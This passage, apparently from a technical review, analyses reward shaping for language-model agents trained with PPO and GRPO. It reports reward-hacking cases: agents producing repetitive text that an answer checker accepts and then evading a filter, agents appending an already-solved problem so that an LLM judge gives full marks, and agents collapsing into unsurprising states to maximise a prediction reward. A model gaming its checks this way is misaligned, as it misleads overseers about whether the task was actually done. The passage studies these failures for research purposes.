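| Exact match, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.9% | 43.0% | 30% |

The reported gains of 11.8% and 13.6% are relative, equal to 4.4 and 6.2 percentage points. Most of the improvement comes from questions that require combining several facts, where training has to assign credit across more searches. TIPS also beat PPO with four other models, with relative gains in exact match of 7% to 34%.

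A teacher poorly matched to the agent can make results worse than no shaping at all. The same agent's exact match fell to 29.0% with Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher and to 30.0% with a TIPS-trained Qwen3-4B, both well below PPO without shaping, even though both teachers were at least as good at the task as the agent. Xie, Thomas and colleagues conclude that a teacher should behave like the agent, because otherwise a rise in the teacher's probability does not indicate something the agent can use. Even if the potentials from these teachers left the best policy unchanged, 500 training steps were not enough to overcome their effect on learning.

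### Whether the goal stays the same

The proof for TIPS sets the potential of the final state to zero, as Grześ's correction requires. Xie, Thomas and colleagues write that subtracting a constant from Φ can always achieve this, but no single constant works for every episode, because the final probability differs between episodes. Their pseudocode takes differences between successive potentials and does not set the final one to zero.

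If the training program does the same, the agent keeps a bonus for ending in a state where the teacher assigns the correct answer a high probability. With α = 0.15, an episode that ends with this probability at 90% receives 0.16 more reward than one that ends at 30%, whatever the agent answers. A policy that gathered better evidence could be up to 16 percentage points less accurate and still receive more reward. Good evidence and correct answers usually go together, so the distortion is probably mild.

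The leftover bonus may explain part of the gain. These experiments used PPO with settings that credit each action with the whole remaining return, so shaping that canceled exactly would only have changed the baseline. The leftover bonus, however, distinguishes a failed episode that found the right passage from one that found nothing. Testing TIPS with the final potential set to zero would separate the bonus's effect from that of the rest of the shaping.

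A variant gives a reward only when the teacher's probability exceeds its previous high in the episode, and it never penalizes a turn. The paper argues that this also preserves the best policy, but the sum of these rewards depends on the highest probability reached, which the agent's searches determine. The variant's exact-match score was 35.2%, lower than PPO's.

Truncated responses need the same care as time limits in robot tasks. If the agent raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 90% and then runs out of tokens before answering, it earns a reward of 0.43 unless the program sets the potential to zero at the cutoff.

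PPO uses clipping to limit how far one batch can change the probability of an action, and further pushes beyond that limit have no effect. A baseline's effects average to zero only if all the upward and downward pushes count, so with clipping they cancel only approximately. This can change the course of training, but not the rewards or which policy earns the most. It matters little when the program makes a single update per batch, because the probabilities have not yet moved when that update is made.

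### Normalizing within a group

GRPO, another common algorithm, has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Adding correct shaping terms to each response's total reward shifts every total by the same amount, −Φ(prompt), and subtracting the average removes this shift. The shaping therefore leaves the agent's goal unchanged, but the agent learns exactly as it would without it.

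Step scores can affect this form of GRPO only if they do not fully cancel. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents a shaping reward for GRPO and a proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged. But the potential is zero for the question but not for the finished response, so the shaping terms sum to the finished response's score. The agent therefore receives an ordinary bonus for reasoning that the scorer rates highly, and the invariance theorem does not cover this bonus.

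Dividing by the standard deviation can make even tiny leftover step rewards dominate the training signal. Suppose four responses all fail, and leftover step rewards give them totals of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. After normalization these become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, which are as large as the signals from a group with successes. Making the step rewards ten times smaller doesn't change the normalized values, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor.

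Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents to do household tasks in a text-based simulator. At each step, the agent also predicted part of what it would see next. It earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy, and 10 for completing a task. All eleven runs that kept the prediction reward with standard normalization collapsed. In the household tasks, the agents completed almost nothing because they stayed in situations where nothing surprising happened and their predictions were almost perfect. Reducing the factor from 0.1 to 0.01 did not help. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of training without the prediction reward, but not above it.

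The invariance theorem did not apply here because the score depended on the agent's predictions and not just on the state. The program also normalized the reward of each step separately, so the differences never added up to a total in which they could cancel. Such normalization would cause the same problem for a model's progress estimates, even if they depended only on the state.

Training can avoid collapse even when step rewards are used in groups where every response is wrong. *IG-Search* (2026) uses GRPO and rewards search queries for the information they add, which still gives the agent a signal in these groups. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it reached an average exact match of 43.0%, 1.6 points above the best method that rewards only whole responses.

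### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

In mathematics and programming, a program can compare an answer with the known one or run tests on the code. These checks provide a task reward for shaping to preserve, which is an advantage over robot tasks where a model's score is the only definition of the goal.

The answer checker can also accept responses it should reject. In one run, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores and combined them with checked answers. The agent began to produce long, highly repetitive responses that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. A filter that marked these responses as wrong did not help much, because the agent found kinds of repetition that the filter missed.

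An essay or a piece of advice has no correct answer to compare it with, so another model has to judge the outcome as well. TIPS would need changes to work there, since its potential requires the correct answer in advance. *ScalePRM* (2025) used a model as the only judge, but on mathematics problems, so that the researchers could still check the answers. The agent failed to solve the assigned problem, then appended a different problem that was already solved, and the judge gave the response full marks. Two of the judges were giving the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps.

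Format rules fixed this by requiring exactly one final answer and no text after it. With these rules, agents trained with a judge that examined each step outperformed agents trained on checked answers. The rules close a loophole that the researchers had already found, and they could find it because they knew the correct answers. Potential-based shaping would not have closed this loophole, just as it would not have fixed the faulty success test in NetHack.
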